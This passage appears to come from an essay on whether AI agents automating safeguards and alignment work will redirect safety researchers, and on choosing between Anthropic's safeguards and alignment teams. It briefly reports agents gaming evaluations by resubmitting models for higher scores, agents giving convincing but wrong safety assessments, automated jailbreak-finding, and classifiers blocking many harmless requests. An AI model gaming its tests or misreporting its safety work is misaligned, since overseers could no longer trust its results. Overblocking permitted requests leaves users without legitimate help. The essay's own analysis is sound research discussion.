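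*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in how models come up with ideas. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers later pursued. They often found the right problems but seldom the specific approach. A brilliant idea that nobody had published would score low, so the test measures similarity to human researchers better than it measures quality.

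Automation could free people for other work if safeguards work has a fixed target. Suppose a company will release a model once its testers can no longer find a serious jailbreak in a set number of attempts. If agents meet that target in a week instead of a month, the company can reassign some of the staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes progress of this kind. In February, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system to do this and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

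But Anthropic wanted the system partly because it expects more sophisticated attackers, including government-backed teams. If attackers also use agents, defences will have to keep improving, and the company may need as many people as before. Agents can also make measurable work more attractive. If they let a researcher test ten defences in the time it used to take to test one, the researcher gets ten times as many reportable results from an hour spent on jailbreaks, but no more than before from an hour spent thinking about an alignment problem that nobody can measure. This in effect raises the reward b in the model.

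The same bias could grow within alignment research. Agents can reduce deception on a test, but they have no score to improve when nobody has written a test for the problem. Chen and colleagues say the main obstacles to their approach include unknown failures, rare failures, and failures that appear only after a model has worked for days, which take much longer to test. Monitors also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

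*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. On tasks without clear standards, training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Several agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. A company relying on these assessments might think its alignment work was going well and move its remaining researchers elsewhere.

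AI agents will probably take over much of the work of fixing known failures, because they already do it cheaply. The people this frees would be most useful deciding which dangers to study, writing tests for them and checking the agents' conclusions. But economic incentives don't ensure that they would get those jobs. A manager with a launch in three weeks could just as easily ask them to supervise more jailbreak testing.

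### The argument over joining Anthropic's Safeguards team

Orr's recruitment post started an argument about whether people who could work on either safeguards or alignment should choose safeguards. One commenter said that most people capable of safeguards work could do something even better, such as reducing the risk of misalignment, because misuse was less dangerous and closer to a solution that would take few resources. The commenter also argued that better safeguards on Claude would not prevent misuse of stolen models or of open models, which anyone can download and run. Even among models that companies run themselves, most misuse would involve models from companies other than Anthropic, and those companies probably wouldn't adopt Anthropic's defences.

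An example with invented numbers illustrates how these points combine. Suppose misuse is half as dangerous as misalignment, 30% of that danger comes from models that companies run themselves, and Anthropic accounts for a third of that 30%. Anthropic's safeguards would then address a danger one-twentieth as large as misalignment. If an alignment researcher reduced the danger from misalignment by some percentage, a safeguards engineer would have to reduce this smaller danger by 20 times that percentage to do as much good. That is possible because misuse is the more tractable problem. If the other companies copied everything the engineer did, about seven times the researcher's percentage would be enough.

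Events since 2025 partly support the view that misuse is becoming a solved problem. Anthropic's newest classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs. When Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, although expert testers were still trying. But the company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. Cybersecurity has been especially hard because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic had to double its staff on the problem and block many harmless requests, which frustrated customers.

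The point about other models has held up well for ordinary abilities, since competitors' weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities involved in the Fable 5 suspension. Safeguards can still delay the misuse of abilities that only the most capable model has. The commenter estimated that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best ones. Software companies could repair many vulnerabilities in that time, but it is probably too short to prepare for a new disease.

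Safeguards might also lengthen that gap. Orr argued that companies with open models keep up largely by distilling the leading developers' models, so a pause by the leading developers would slow those companies too. By the same reasoning, a safeguards team that stops distillation would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities in open models. It would not prevent the theft of model weights, which is the security team's job.

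The commenter claimed that safeguards work is unlikely to spread. Orr replied that what Anthropic did had influenced him while he worked at Google DeepMind, and said Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. Both companies have since published research on misuse probes, though DeepMind might have done so anyway, since the idea of a probe is much older than either company's system. The unfinished industry scale for jailbreak severity is a clearer example of shared work. The commenter's claim now looks too pessimistic for large companies that want to be seen as careful, but it may still be right about developers that don't.

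Another commenter thought the main reason to join a safeguards team was that its methods, and the policies built around them, might also help against misalignment. The commenter considered it reasonable to believe that safeguards work could help about as much as a job on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who deliberately worked on problems common to misuse and misalignment. The later finding that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked three of the models' own attacks supports this view. Laws that now require developers to assess loss of control as well as misuse also support it, although safeguards teams are not solely responsible for them.

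The same commenter still advised people who mainly care about misalignment to prefer the alignment science team, unless they were much better suited to safeguards or had found an especially promising project there. Later work supports this advice, since Anthropic reduced the biased reasoning behind one of the attacks through further training. A person who could contribute to that training should have a good reason for building classifiers instead. Ten years of experience catching spammers is probably a good reason, because that experience is worth much more to a safeguards team.

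All of this assumes that misalignment is the greater danger, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that misuse could be catastrophic too. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes an essay in which he described a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions of people. If he is correct, a company may be right to move alignment researchers to safeguards before releasing a dangerous model. Alignment research would slow down, but the delay could be worth it if the model would otherwise help someone carry out such an attack within months.

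Amodei has a commercial interest in safeguards that let his company sell its models, but people without such an interest also think developers do too little about present harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* also mentions cases in which people used Claude for fraud, for attempts to write malware and to steal data from the Mexican government. For the victims of those crimes, a researcher who moved from alignment to safeguards would have been working on the more urgent problem.
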